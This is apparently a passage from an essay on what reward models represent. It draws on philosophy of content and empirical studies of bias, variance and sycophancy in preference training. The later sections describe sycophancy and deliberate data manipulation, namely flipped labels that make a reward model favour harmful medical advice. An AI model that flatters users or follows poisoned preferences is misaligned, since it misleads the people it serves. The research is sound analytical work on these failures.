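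The main reply is that people's judgements can depend on the facts. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, argues that at least some language models have internal states that refer to things in the world. According to *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), part of their argument is that fine-tuning can make a model more likely to produce outputs that people have labelled as true, which could give the model a function that involves the world and not just text. *Are language models rational?* (2024) goes further, claiming that human feedback can select internal states because they contribute to truthfulness. On this view, truth becomes part of the standard by which those states are correct, so they can count as beliefs. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about representing the world, but it starts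 from theories based on information and structure.

These replies concern the language model being trained, and they are less convincing for reward models. They work best when the truth of a response affected the annotator's choice. If annotators had looked up the autumn hormone, they would have found that it doesn't exist and probably chosen the short answer. Training on many such choices would select for states that track accuracy, at least on questions annotators can check. If they didn't look it up, their choice reflects only what sounded right to them. Two datasets with similar prompts and responses could therefore support different contents, depending on whether the annotators checked the facts.

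Even careful annotators make mistakes, and when they do, the loss is still computed from their choice. The ICML paper's conclusion is therefore more plausible for a reward model trained only on people's comparisons than for one whose labels come from a program that checks the answers. With such a program, whether a sum is correct can affect the label without anyone having a belief about it.

### Twin reward models

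If content depends on history, two physically identical systems can differ in what they represent. Donald Davidson illustrated this in 1987 by imagining that lightning strikes a swamp and happens to assemble an exact physical copy of him. This "Swampman" behaves just as Davidson would. But Swampman has no past, so standard teleosemantics implies that none of Swampman's thoughts are about anything, a conclusion many people find hard to accept.

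Suppose, similarly, that a company trains a reward model on annotators' comparisons, and a random-number generator happens to produce the same weights. Both networks give the autumn-hormone answer the same high score through the same calculation. According to standard teleosemantics, only the trained model's score has content.

Suppose a third network reaches the same weights after training on the choices of annotators who were told to pick the longer answer. Its developer built it to measure length, whereas the company built its model to measure quality. If what a network represents depends on what it was built to measure, the same score for the same answer is correct in the third network and wrong in the company's model.

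With billions of weights, these coincidences would never happen in practice, but the example shows what each theory takes content to depend on. An ordinary downloaded copy of a reward model is a different case because its weights come from the original's training, whereas the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy specifies that no machine copied Swampman from Davidson.

The twins seem to count against teleosemantics because they would behave identically in every use, ranking responses the same way and training the same policies. Fodor argued that sciences should classify things by their causal powers, which would put Davidson's beliefs and Swampman's in the same category. Teleosemanticists answer that biologists don't classify things this way. The failed kidneys of someone on dialysis have lost the powers of healthy kidneys, but they still count as kidneys.

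Teleosemanticists also have several replies to the intuition itself. Fred Dretske imagined a storm in a junkyard assembling a duplicate of an old car, except that the needle on its "fuel gauge" doesn't move with the amount of fuel. We may want to call the gauge broken, but nobody designed it to do anything, so it hasn't failed at anything. Dretske suggests revising our intuitions about Swampman in the same way. Likewise, if the random twin gives a high score to a false answer, its weights have no history that would make this a mistake.

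Millikan and Neander compare content to water. Before chemists discovered that water is H₂O, people could easily imagine water made of something else, but they were wrong to think it possible. If content depends by nature on history, we may be making the same mistake when we imagine that Swampman has thoughts. Papineau gives a weaker reply. He says teleosemantics describes what content is in the actual world, so a merely possible exception doesn't refute it. Critics such as Peter Schulte object that if Swampman could have thoughts, teleosemantics hasn't reduced content to selection.

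Shea accepts that a newly formed swamp creature represents nothing, and argues that this is the right result. One such creature might reliably catch moving objects, while another might reliably knock them away with the edge of its hand. If neither has a past, nothing makes catching a success and knocking away a failure. Once the creatures start to learn from the results, their states can acquire content.

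A reward model's weights usually stay fixed after training, so the random twin wouldn't learn anything from use. But on Shea's account, people can also give a system a function by adopting it for a purpose. If a developer tested the random twin, found that its scores matched annotators' choices, and started using it for that reason, the scores could acquire content without any change to the weights.

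Some people try to avoid the problem by saying that Swampman's thoughts look as if something had optimised them to fit the world. A participant in the online discussion *Teleosemantics & Swampman* objects that this abandons the theory, because an actual history of optimisation no longer determines the content.

The intuition may also be weaker for reward models than for people. Swampman is a hard case partly because many philosophers think a physical duplicate of a conscious person would also be conscious. If something seems red to Swampman, then he apparently has at least one state that is about something. We can deny that the random twin's scores are about anything without explaining away an experience.

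### Four ways the questions could be separate

What a reward model represents and what made it that way could be separate questions in meaning, in evidence, in explanation or in practice. Whether we can answer the first without answering the second depends on which kind of separation we mean.

What a reward model represents is separate in meaning from its training history if it doesn't depend on that history at all. Teleosemantics in its standard form rules this out, as the twins show, and so do Shea's and Williams's accounts, although they give present organisation a larger role. On Williams's view, examining the network might show that an internal state matches both the accuracy of answers and the confidence of their tone, but we need the history to say what counts as success, and so which match matters. Only accounts that set the standard in some other way, such as Nanay's or one that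 lets researchers stipulate the task, allow a full separation in meaning.

Even if training history fixes what a reward model represents, we may be able to find out what it represents without investigating that history. People could recognise water long before they knew it was H₂O, and teleosemanticists accept that we can often tell what someone is thinking without knowing anything about the functions involved. This works when a system's present behaviour and organisation are a good guide to what shaped it. All the theories allow this to some extent, and even someone who thinks history is irrelevant to content can use history as evidence of content.

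However, behaviour alone may be a poor guide to training history. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) reports an experiment on pairs of small image-recognition networks. The networks in each pair started with identical weights, trained on the same tasks in opposite orders, and then received the same further training. Of 20 pairs trained on handwritten digits, 16 met a preset standard for matching behaviour. The two networks in these pairs still disagreed on about 3.1% of predictions, and their internal states differed in ways that reflected the original task order. Inspecting a network may therefore reveal traces of its history that its accuracy doesn't, although no inspection could tell the twin reward models apart. The researchers also knew both histories and could compare the networks in each pair, which is easier than working out an unknown history from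 one network.

Whether we can explain a reward model without its training history depends on what we want to explain. Shea distinguishes explaining how a system produces an outcome from explaining why it has a mechanism that does so. For a reward model, these are the mechanism question and the historical question. All the theories can accept this division, but they disagree about whether history is needed to explain why the high score for the autumn-hormone answer counts as a mistake. Teleosemanticists, Shea and Williams need history to explain this, while someone who stipulates that the task is to measure quality does not.

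Developers can often repair a reward model without knowing its history. Removing the "length" direction from the hidden state, as Fein and colleagues did, would have the same effect on both twins. This is true on every theory, because the effect depends on the weights and not on how they came about. Developers need a reason to think the network should behave differently, but that reason can come from their own aims, whatever the score represents. History matters when they train a replacement. If the length bias came from the annotators' choices, training a new network on the same comparisons will probably bring it back.

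## How far the preference data determine the learned reward

A reward model retrained on the same comparisons might not have all the same tendencies, because the comparisons don't determine some of them. Those tendencies depend on something else, such as the base model, the random numbers used in training, or the way the network computes its score. One reason the comparisons don't determine every tendency is partial identifiability. Another is that real datasets are limited, so reward models that are equally accurate on familiar responses can still disagree about unfamiliar ones, which researchers call underspecification.

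### The same comparisons with different base models

The most direct evidence about base models comes from *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), which studied ten leading public reward models. Six started from versions of Llama, Meta's family of language models, and four from Gemma, Google's family. The researchers recorded how each reward model scored possible one-word answers to 54 versions of a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Half the versions asked about the best thing and half about the worst.

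The researchers sorted the answers using word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated for studying how people use language. One set of lists covers agency, the pursuit of individual goals ("freedom", "success", "ability"), and communion, the forming of relationships ("love", "family", "friendship"). When the question was what the best thing is, agency words ranked higher in the Llama-based models and communion words ranked higher in the Gemma-based ones. The group averages differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d), which psychologists usually call a medium effect.

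The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing instead of the best, whereas a model that simply gave certain words high scores would favour them under both questions. Results for word lists covering five moral concerns were less consistent. Authority words, for example, ranked higher in the Llama-based models for both questions, so that difference may have little to do with valuing authority.

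The leanings are also relative, because communion words outnumbered agency words among the ten highest-scoring tokens for the best thing even in the Llama-based models. Those models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, while the Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words.

These ten models differ in more than their base model. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while the Llama-based ones have between 3 and 8 billion, and their developers used various datasets and methods. One pair allows a better comparison because the same developer trained both models on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model scored variations of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based one scored variations of "Freedom" highest.

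### The reward implied by two language models

If the leanings came from the base models, the base models should show them too. Christian and colleagues measured the probabilities that two small language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, assigned to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers. They found the same split, including the reversal for the worst thing. It appeared in both the instruction-tuned versions and the versions trained only to predict text, so it was there before any preference training.

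They also expressed the difference between two language models as a reward. Rearranging the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives

r(x, y) = β log(π₁(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it doesn't affect how responses rank. If π₀ is Gemma and π₁ is Llama, r is the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama under ideal training. The formula works for any two language models that give every response some probability, so it applies here even though Llama wasn't made this way. Researchers can list the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, as they would for an ordinary reward model.

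In practice, very improbable answers dominate this list. Suppose a string of stray characters has a probability of 10⁻¹² under Gemma and 10⁻⁹ under Llama. The logarithm of the ratio is about 6.9, although neither model will ever produce the string. If the probability of "Freedom" is 0.1 under Gemma and 0.5 under Llama, the logarithm of the ratio is only about 1.6. Christian and colleagues therefore weight each answer by its average probability under the two models:

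mixture-weighted score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

Here p is the answer's probability under Gemma and q is its probability under Llama. "Freedom" now scores about 0.48, and the stray characters score almost zero. The weighted score picks out differences that a user could notice, but it is no longer the exact reward that would turn one model into the other.

To check the mixture-weighted score, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with one of ten words related to authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". They then compared the copy with the original on new versions of the question, using the same chat format as in training, and the score ranked those ten words highest. Some alternative measures did equally well. The researchers preferred the mixture-weighted score partly because swapping the two models exactly reverses its ranking.

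"Freedom" scored highest on the "greatest thing ever" question in the comparison from Gemma to Llama, and "Love" scored second to last, just above a formatting symbol. The researchers then compared Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion parameters with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings, and the gap generally grew with model size.

### What more comparisons change

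To isolate the effect of the base model, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical settings. They used either about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset or between 13,000 and 106,000 from the Unified Feedback dataset.

In the Skywork runs, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the first snapshot, after 1,000 training steps. It narrowed over the first four snapshots and then stabilised about a third of the way through training. Over the whole run, the Gemma-based model's ranking of "choice" rose while its rankings of "neighbors" and "volunteers" fell. In the Llama-based model, "families" and "marriages" rose while "accuracy" fell. The comparisons therefore changed how both models ranked these words and moved the two rankings closer together, but some of the difference remained.

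The choice of dataset had little effect on the final gap, but the amount of data mattered. The researchers needed roughly 100,000 or more comparisons to mitigate the gap between Llama and Gemma. With a third base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B, a gap remained even at the largest amount of data. Reward models built on it leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma-based ones did, and this leaning did not shrink during the Skywork run and may have grown.

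The researchers also tested publicly available reward models that another group had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. The Llama-based and Gemma-based versions still differed strikingly. However, that group had kept the part of the network that predicts text and added a loss term to preserve the network's ability to generate text. This may also have preserved the base models' leanings, so the result doesn't show that 630,000 comparisons would be too few to remove the difference under ordinary training.

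Christian and colleagues acknowledge other limits. One-word answers restrict which questions they can study, although earlier experiments with longer answers gave similar results. Different language models divide text into different tokens, which makes them harder to compare. The researchers' own reward models were small, and their work focused on two dimensions of value and a few families of base models. They also don't know how the leanings pass from the base model to the reward model.

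The researchers used low-rank adaptation, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small number of added ones. Training every weight might have erased more of the base model's leaning. The results also appear to include only one run for each combination of base model and dataset. We need to know how much two runs from the same base model would differ before we can judge how much of a gap is due to the base model.

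### Reward models that differ only by chance

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, had already measured this kind of variation. They trained five language models from scratch, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and which text the model sees. They then turned each into a reward model five times, again changing only the seed. This gave 25 reward models for each of three tasks and three model sizes.

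The 25 models were about equally accurate on new examples like those in their training data. The largest models (3 billion parameters) averaged 71.4% accuracy at predicting which summary of a Reddit post people preferred, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. The researchers then had a language model write many summaries of each post and used one reward model to pick the best. The table shows how far other reward models agreed with that pick.

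| | The reward model that made the pick | Others from the same pretraining run | Others from different pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for the best of 64 summaries | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |
| Chance of making the same pick from 16 summaries | – | 57% | 40% |

A randomly chosen summary scored 0.67 on average, so all the reward models rated the picks much better than average. But two reward models with different pretraining seeds usually picked different summaries, even though they were trained on the same comparisons and were about equally accurate. Models that shared a pretraining run agreed more often, so part of the disagreement arose before preference training.

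These differences affect the policies trained with reward models. As Eisenstein and colleagues trained a policy with one reward model, agreement between different reward models' rankings of its responses kept falling. It fell most when the KL penalty was weak, and it was lower between models with different pretraining seeds. A policy trained this way becomes tuned to one reward model's scoring, including some patterns that another run on the same data would not have produced.

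If these idiosyncrasies are random, averaging several reward models should help. When Eisenstein and colleagues used a single reward model to choose the best of 64 summaries, a larger reward model scored the chosen summary higher than an ordinary one 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% when they averaged five reward models from the same pretraining run, and to 90% when the five came from different pretraining runs.

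Averaging didn't remove mistakes that the reward models shared. In one task, where the reward models scored a helpful assistant's replies, about 8% of the replies that annotators preferred were in list format, as were about 8% of those they rejected. After training with the averaged reward models, about half of the policy's replies were lists. The same happened with three of the five reward models individually. So even when reward models from different runs share a tendency, we can't assume that annotators had that preference. The tendency might come from the networks' common design or pretraining text, or from some other quality that annotators liked and that lists happen to have.

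### What an ensemble of ten can show

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, describe ten "independently-trained, identically configured" reward models built from Gemma 2B and used together as an ensemble. The models gave widely varying scores to the same correct answer about who created Superman. The researchers attribute such variation partly to limited preference data and partly to randomness in training.

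The models were less independent than this description suggests. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, by the same three researchers, reports the same Superman example and describes the training. The researchers first trained one complete reward model. They then added nine more scalar heads, froze the rest of the network, and trained only the ten heads, each of which has 2,048 weights. All ten models therefore compute their scores from the same hidden states and can differ only in how they weight the numbers in them.

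Much of their disagreement also has no effect on rankings. Scores ran from 1 to 20, and the table shows the average variance across the ten heads on two sets of test questions.

| Test questions | Variance in the score of the better response | Variance in the gap between the two responses |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

On the reasoning questions, the heads gave almost the same differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, so they differed mainly in the constant added to every reward for a prompt, which preference comparisons do not determine.

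The heads disagree more on chat questions, but they all share the rest of the network, so comparing them can't detect disagreements like those between reward models from Eisenstein and colleagues' different pretraining runs. A developer who trusts a score because the ten heads agree could therefore be overconfident.

Work on trained policies suggests that even tiny differences between training runs can matter. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) reports 20 runs of the same training procedure on a small Qwen model. The rate at which the model disclosed its failures varied 3.9 times as much across runs as the rate at which it solved its tasks. Changing only low-level details of the computer's arithmetic, with the seed and data order fixed, could alter the disclosure rate. Preference training may be similarly sensitive where the comparisons provide little guidance, though this experiment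 didn't involve reward models.

### How the score is computed

Two reward models can also generalise differently when they share both their data and their starting weights. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared two ways of computing the score. An explicit reward model uses a scalar head on the final hidden state. An implicit reward model has no such head, and its score is

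r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

where π is the language model during training and π_ref is its starting version. This is the same kind of reward that Christian and colleagues calculated for Gemma and Llama, except that it compares two stages of one model and developers train it directly on comparisons. Both kinds of reward model can use the same Bradley–Terry loss.

In a simple experiment, Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over responses that disagreed, using four responses of each type. Both kinds of model ranked the original responses perfectly. When the researchers reworded the responses without changing their meaning, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly. This is far worse than guessing, and it means the implicit models almost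 always preferred the reworded response that disagreed.

The mathematics of a training step explains how this can happen. Suppose that training adjusts only the head of an explicit reward model. After one comparison, the score of a new response changes in proportion to

h(new) · (h(chosen) − h(rejected))

where h is the hidden state for the prompt and response, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. The score rises if the new response's hidden state is more like the chosen response's than the rejected one's. Hidden states tend to reflect meaning, so a reworded version of the chosen response usually gains as well.

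For an implicit reward model, the change also depends on which tokens the responses contain. If the chosen response starts with "Yes", training makes "Yes" more probable as the first word. The probabilities of all possible first words must add up to one, so "Sure" may become less probable, and its score can then fall even though it means the same thing as "Yes". Similarly, making "No" less probable can raise the score of another way of disagreeing.

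Razin and colleagues found a less extreme version of this difference in realistic training. The table shows the average accuracy of reward models they built from six language models and trained on UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset.

| Test responses | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| New examples from UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same examples, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
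| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The implicit models did better on mathematics and code, so neither kind is better in every setting. The researchers don't have an explanation for this, and say other factors probably matter too. Their mathematical analysis assumes that hidden states stay fixed during training, but their experiments did not hold them fixed.

They rejected another explanation for the implicit models' weakness, that these models must learn to produce good responses as well as recognise them. They tested this with a puzzle whose solution is a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. Implicit reward models distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, but never produced a correct route.

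What a reward model learns from a set of comparisons therefore depends on how the network computes its score. From the same examples, one kind of reward model learned to reward agreement and the other to reward particular words.

### Whether the score represents the base model's values

Christian and colleagues' results support the claim that a reward model's scores carry information about its base model. Someone who saw the model's highest-scoring answers could guess with better-than-chance accuracy whether it came from Llama or Gemma. The results don't establish that a Llama-based reward model represents Llama's values.

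But a score carries information about many of its causes. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment, the pretraining seed affected which summary a reward model ranked first, and it would be strange to say that the scores represented the seed's values. Pretraining can influence scores even when there are no values for the reward model to inherit. The Llama and Gemma leanings are more systematic than differences between seeds, since they persist across model sizes and reverse when the question is reversed. This makes them better candidates for values, but it doesn't establish that they are values.

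When a base model trained only on text gives "Freedom" a high probability, it is predicting how a text will continue. Its leaning toward "Freedom" may reflect what people in the training text call the greatest thing. If so, the reward model may have inherited an estimate of what people say rather than the base model's own values.

The leaning could also pass to the reward model in more than one way. The base model's hidden states might already contain something like an assessment of each answer, which the new head learns to use. Or the hidden state for "freedom" might resemble those of good answers more closely in Llama than in Gemma. Razin and colleagues' formula implies that the same comparisons would then raise the score of "freedom" more in the Llama-based model, even if neither base model contained any assessment. The base models' probabilities show the same leaning, but this doesn't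 rule out the second explanation, because language models compute those probabilities from their hidden states too.

The Gemma-based and Llama-based models could disagree about "Love" and "Freedom" without either being wrong if each represented its own base model's values. But if their scores represent what the same annotators would choose, they can't both be right unless the annotators are evenly split. Theories that base content on learning support the reading based on annotators' choices, because ordinary preference training doesn't reward a model for matching its base model. On these theories, a leaning inherited from the base model is a source of error in the score rather than what the score represents.

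Some reward models also clearly depart from their base models. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, studied a reward model built from Llama 3.1 8B and trained on 26 million comparisons. They tested it on 799 pairs of responses, one giving sound advice and the other plausible but harmful advice. The reward model never scored the harmful advice higher, whereas the language model it was built from gave the harmful advice a higher average probability per token in 24.8% of pairs. A probability isn't a judgement of quality, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they don't support the idea that the reward model simply expresses the language model's preferences.

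Puri and Prakash reversed the reward model's preference with a small amount of further training, using 1,000 pairs of medical responses in which the harmful one was labelled as better. The reward model then scored harmful advice higher in 87.6% of the test pairs, most of which had nothing to do with medicine. Training the language model on the same pairs raised its rate of preferring harmful advice only to 66.8%. When the researchers instead trained the reward model to prefer politer medical advice, it favoured harmful advice in 9.5% of pairs, so most of the reversal came from the content of the comparisons.

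All 1,000 pairs contrasted harmful advice with sound advice, while ordinary preference data seldom contrasts agency with communion. That is probably why 1,000 comparisons could have the effect they did, when tens of thousands didn't remove a leaning towards "Freedom" or "Love". *Value Drifts* (2025) reports a similar pattern in language models. In widely used preference datasets, the preferred and rejected responses express similar values, so training on them mostly leaves a model's existing values in place. Datasets with a stronger contrast can shift those values. We can therefore infer little from the number of comparisons about how far they determine a particular preference, unless we also know how often the two responses differ in the relevant way.

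A reward model's apparent link to a family of language models can also come from its preference data. Fein and colleagues found that reward models' scores correlate with how much more probable a response is under particular language models than under others. The correlation appeared in recent reward models and in an older one built on DeBERTa, which isn't from the Llama, Gemma or Qwen families. Popular preference datasets contain many responses written by models from those families, so a reward model could learn from the comparisons to score their style higher, whatever its own base model.

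Researchers could test more directly whether a base model's leaning carries over to the reward model by changing only that leaning. They could train two reward models on the same comparisons, one starting from Christian and colleagues' copy of Gemma that favors authority and the other from the original. Any consistent difference in how the two scored "obedience" would come from the change to the base model, and repeating the experiment with several seeds would show whether the difference was larger than chance would produce. The experiment would not show whether a high score for "obedience" represented the copy's preference or a mistaken estimate of the annotators' preference.

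## Whether a reward model's preferences can be predicted from its data

Chance and the base model influence some of a reward model's tendencies, but developers choose the comparisons and can study them before training. If annotators usually rejected responses that refused a request, a developer might expect the reward model to score refusals low. That expectation could still be wrong if the annotators had some other reason for their choices, or if the network learns the pattern more strongly than the data warrant.

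### What a dataset can measure

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators express. A preference is measurable if the two responses in a pair differ in the relevant way. If both responses in every pair reflect secular values, or both reflect traditional ones, the annotators' choices can't show which values they prefer. An expressed preference is a difference that predicts which response annotators choose.

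To find the measurable preferences, Movva and colleagues turn each response in a pair into an embedding and subtract one embedding from the other. They then train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This is a small network that represents a list of numbers as features, only a few of which are active at once. Theirs has 32 features, with about four active for a typical pair. This step doesn't use the annotators' choices, so a developer could do it before paying for annotation.

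A language model then reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes how the two responses differ, such as "uses emojis". To check the description, another language model uses it to judge which response in each of 300 new pairs shows the feature more. The researchers keep the feature only if these judgements correlate significantly with its activity.

Only then do they look at what annotators chose. For each feature, they fit the formula

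P(A chosen) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

where z is how much more strongly response A shows the feature than response B, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α, β and γ are numbers fitted to the data. The size of β shows how strongly annotators favour or avoid the feature. Including ℓ prevents a preference for long answers from looking like a preference for something that long answers tend to contain.

Movva and colleagues applied this method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. In two of them, PRISM and Community Alignment, annotators received the same instruction to start conversations about values, but the datasets can measure different preferences because their responses vary in different ways. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differ mostly in style, tone and whether they engage with the question. Community Alignment's responses came from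 one language model, which was asked for four responses with diverse values, and they differ more in content, such as whether they mention social justice.

The table shows some of the expressed preferences. LMArena is a website where users compare chatbots.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists or bold type | +19 |
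| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

LMArena's users vote against refusals, while HH-RLHF's annotators favour them when a request is violent or illegal. If a developer combines the two datasets, the reward model's preference about refusals may depend on how many comparisons come from each.

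The short list of describable features predicts annotators' choices moderately well. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, the features averaged 0.672 and a reward model trained on the same data averaged 0.766, so the features achieved about two-thirds of the reward model's advantage over guessing. However, these scores measure how well the features predict annotators' choices, and a reward model could make its predictions using different features.

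If training on LMArena's comparisons makes a reward model score refusals low, reversing the relevant choices should raise those scores. Movva and colleagues tested this prediction. A reward model trained on the original comparisons picked the right response on only 8.9% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2, far below the 25% expected from guessing. They then swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the 1,000 comparisons where the refusal feature was strongest, and trained again. Accuracy on the safety questions rose to 46.2%, with no significant change on the other parts of the benchmark.

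This is good evidence about what caused the low scores for refusals, because the researchers changed only the training history. But it covers one feature in one dataset, and the feature is unusually strong.

### Comparing the data with the trained model

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, compared two public reward models from the OpenAssistant project. Both were trained on the same three datasets, and one was also trained on HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the responses in HH-RLHF for 19 features. Two, helpfulness and harmlessness, were targets the dataset was meant to teach. The other 17, such as eloquence and positive tone, were "spoilers" that a model might learn by accident. The researchers then estimated how many points each feature added to a response's score when the prompt and the other features stayed the same.

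Harmlessness lowered a response's score by 0.85 points in the model that had not trained on HH-RLHF and raised it by 2.09 points in the model that had. The effect of eloquence fell from 1.40 points to 0.81. Both changes are what the dataset's makers intended.

Individual comparisons were harder to predict. The model trained on HH-RLHF still scored the rejected response higher in 26% of the dataset's own comparisons, compared with 43% for the model trained without it. In 8% of comparisons, only the model trained without HH-RLHF agreed with the annotator.

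Many of these disagreements may reflect odd choices by annotators. When GPT-4 Turbo's labels favoured one response, they agreed with the annotator on 86% of the pairs where both reward models also agreed with the annotator, but on only 34% of the pairs where both disagreed. A developer would therefore often predict the reward model's rankings of such pairs better by expecting it to follow the general pattern in the data than by expecting it to repeat each annotator's choice. But GPT-4 Turbo labelled 73% of the pairs as having no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness, so this explanation covers only a minority of the dataset.

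Revel and colleagues also had a language model reword 1% of the comparisons while keeping their meaning. The reward model's agreement with annotators fell from 74% to 71%. Of the features they examined, only positive tone had a significant effect. When the chosen response became less positive, or the rejected one more positive, the odds that the reward model would switch to the wrong response rose by about 12–13%.

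### How reward models exaggerate biases

A reward model can also learn a feature from its data and then favour it more often than people do. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested this for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They used a language model to rewrite responses so that one response in each pair showed more of a feature, and asked three people to judge each of 100 pairs per feature. They compared the majority's choices with those of three language models acting as judges and four reward models trained on the Skywork dataset.

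Across all five features, the models disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of cases. The reward models disagreed most often on jargon and vagueness, more than half the time for each. They disagreed least on list formatting, about 15% of the time, because people also liked lists. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues likewise found in *From Lists to Emojis* that human evaluators, GPT-4 and leading reward models all have strong biases towards lists, bold type and emojis. A reward model's preference for lists may therefore accurately reflect what annotators chose, even if developers don't want it.

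The training data leaned only slightly towards jargon. When just one of the two responses used it, annotators chose that response 54.4% of the time. But even a slight lean can produce a very consistent ranking. Suppose a reward model learned this figure exactly and two responses differed only in jargon. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the response with jargon would score about 0.18 points higher. This would happen in every such pair, so a researcher counting which response scored higher would find that the model preferred jargon 100% of the time.

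Some apparent exaggeration can therefore arise even when the reward model has estimated annotators' choices correctly, and it may still affect the policy. With a KL penalty of β = 1, a reward gap of 0.18 multiplies the odds of the response with jargon by about 1.2, but with β = 0.1 it multiplies them by about 6.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the models sometimes favoured what people disliked. In the rewritten pairs, the amount of a feature had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. People also liked jargon less in these pairs than the training data would suggest, possibly because jargon in ordinary data often comes with other qualities, such as expertise, whereas the rewriting added only jargon. The people who judged the rewritten pairs were also not the ones who labelled the training data.

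Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models by changing their data. They took comparisons in which neither response showed a feature, rewrote the rejected response to include the feature, and kept that response labelled as rejected. Further training on these examples reduced average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The reward models had not favoured lists or flattery more often than people did, so the new examples made them favour these features too rarely.

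### Sycophancy

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had already used preference data to explain sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to tell users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, they had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 features. A simple statistical model predicted annotators' choices from these features with 71.3% accuracy. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data was about 72% accurate.

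Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though annotators also favoured truthful responses. No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

These results suggest that annotators' choices encourage sycophancy, but not that the simple model explains the reward model's preferences. Two predictors with these accuracies could disagree on up to 57% of comparisons if they were never wrong on the same one. Sharma and colleagues therefore also optimised responses against the reward model used to train Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot. This increased some forms of sycophancy and decreased others, perhaps because the reward model also favoured features that compete with sycophancy.

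Sycophancy has persisted through several generations of reward models, and Fein and colleagues still found it in the five high-quality ones they tested. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that language models acting as judges chose the flattering version of a response about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time. The four reward models they tested chose it about as often as people did, but disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of individual pairs. So knowing how often annotators favour flattery may not help much in predicting which flattering answers a reward model will favour.

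### Tracing a preference to single comparisons

Influence functions approach the historical question by estimating the effect of a single comparison on the trained model, without retraining it. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* applies them to reward models with the formula

influence of comparison i = −g_test · H⁻¹ g_i

Here g_i is the gradient of the loss on comparison i, which shows how the loss changes as each model weight changes, and g_test is the gradient of the loss on a separate test set of comparisons. H is the matrix describing how the gradient of the training loss changes as the model weights change. If the influence is positive, counting comparison i more heavily in training would make the model worse on the test set.

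For example, suppose a reward model has a single weight, w, which is the number of points it adds to the score of the longer of two answers. If annotators chose the longer answer in 60 of 100 comparisons, the loss is lowest when w = log(60/40), or about 0.405. The influence calculation estimates that leaving out one of those 60 choices would lower w by 0.0167. Retraining on the other 99 comparisons would lower it by 0.0168.

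The estimate is worse for large changes. Multiplying it by 20 suggests that leaving out 20 of the choices would lower w by 0.33. In fact w falls by 0.405, to zero, because the remaining choices split 40 to 40.

Whether a comparison counts as harmful depends on the test set. In this example, comparisons that favor longer answers have positive influence if the test set contains only good short answers, and negative influence if it contains only good long ones.

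The researchers planted a length bias by reversing 6.56% of annotators' choices. In a second test, they reversed 4.17% of choices to favour sycophantic responses. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, influence estimates scored 0.80 at identifying the reversed choices for length and 0.711 for sycophancy. Other methods that rank examples numerically scored about 0.6.

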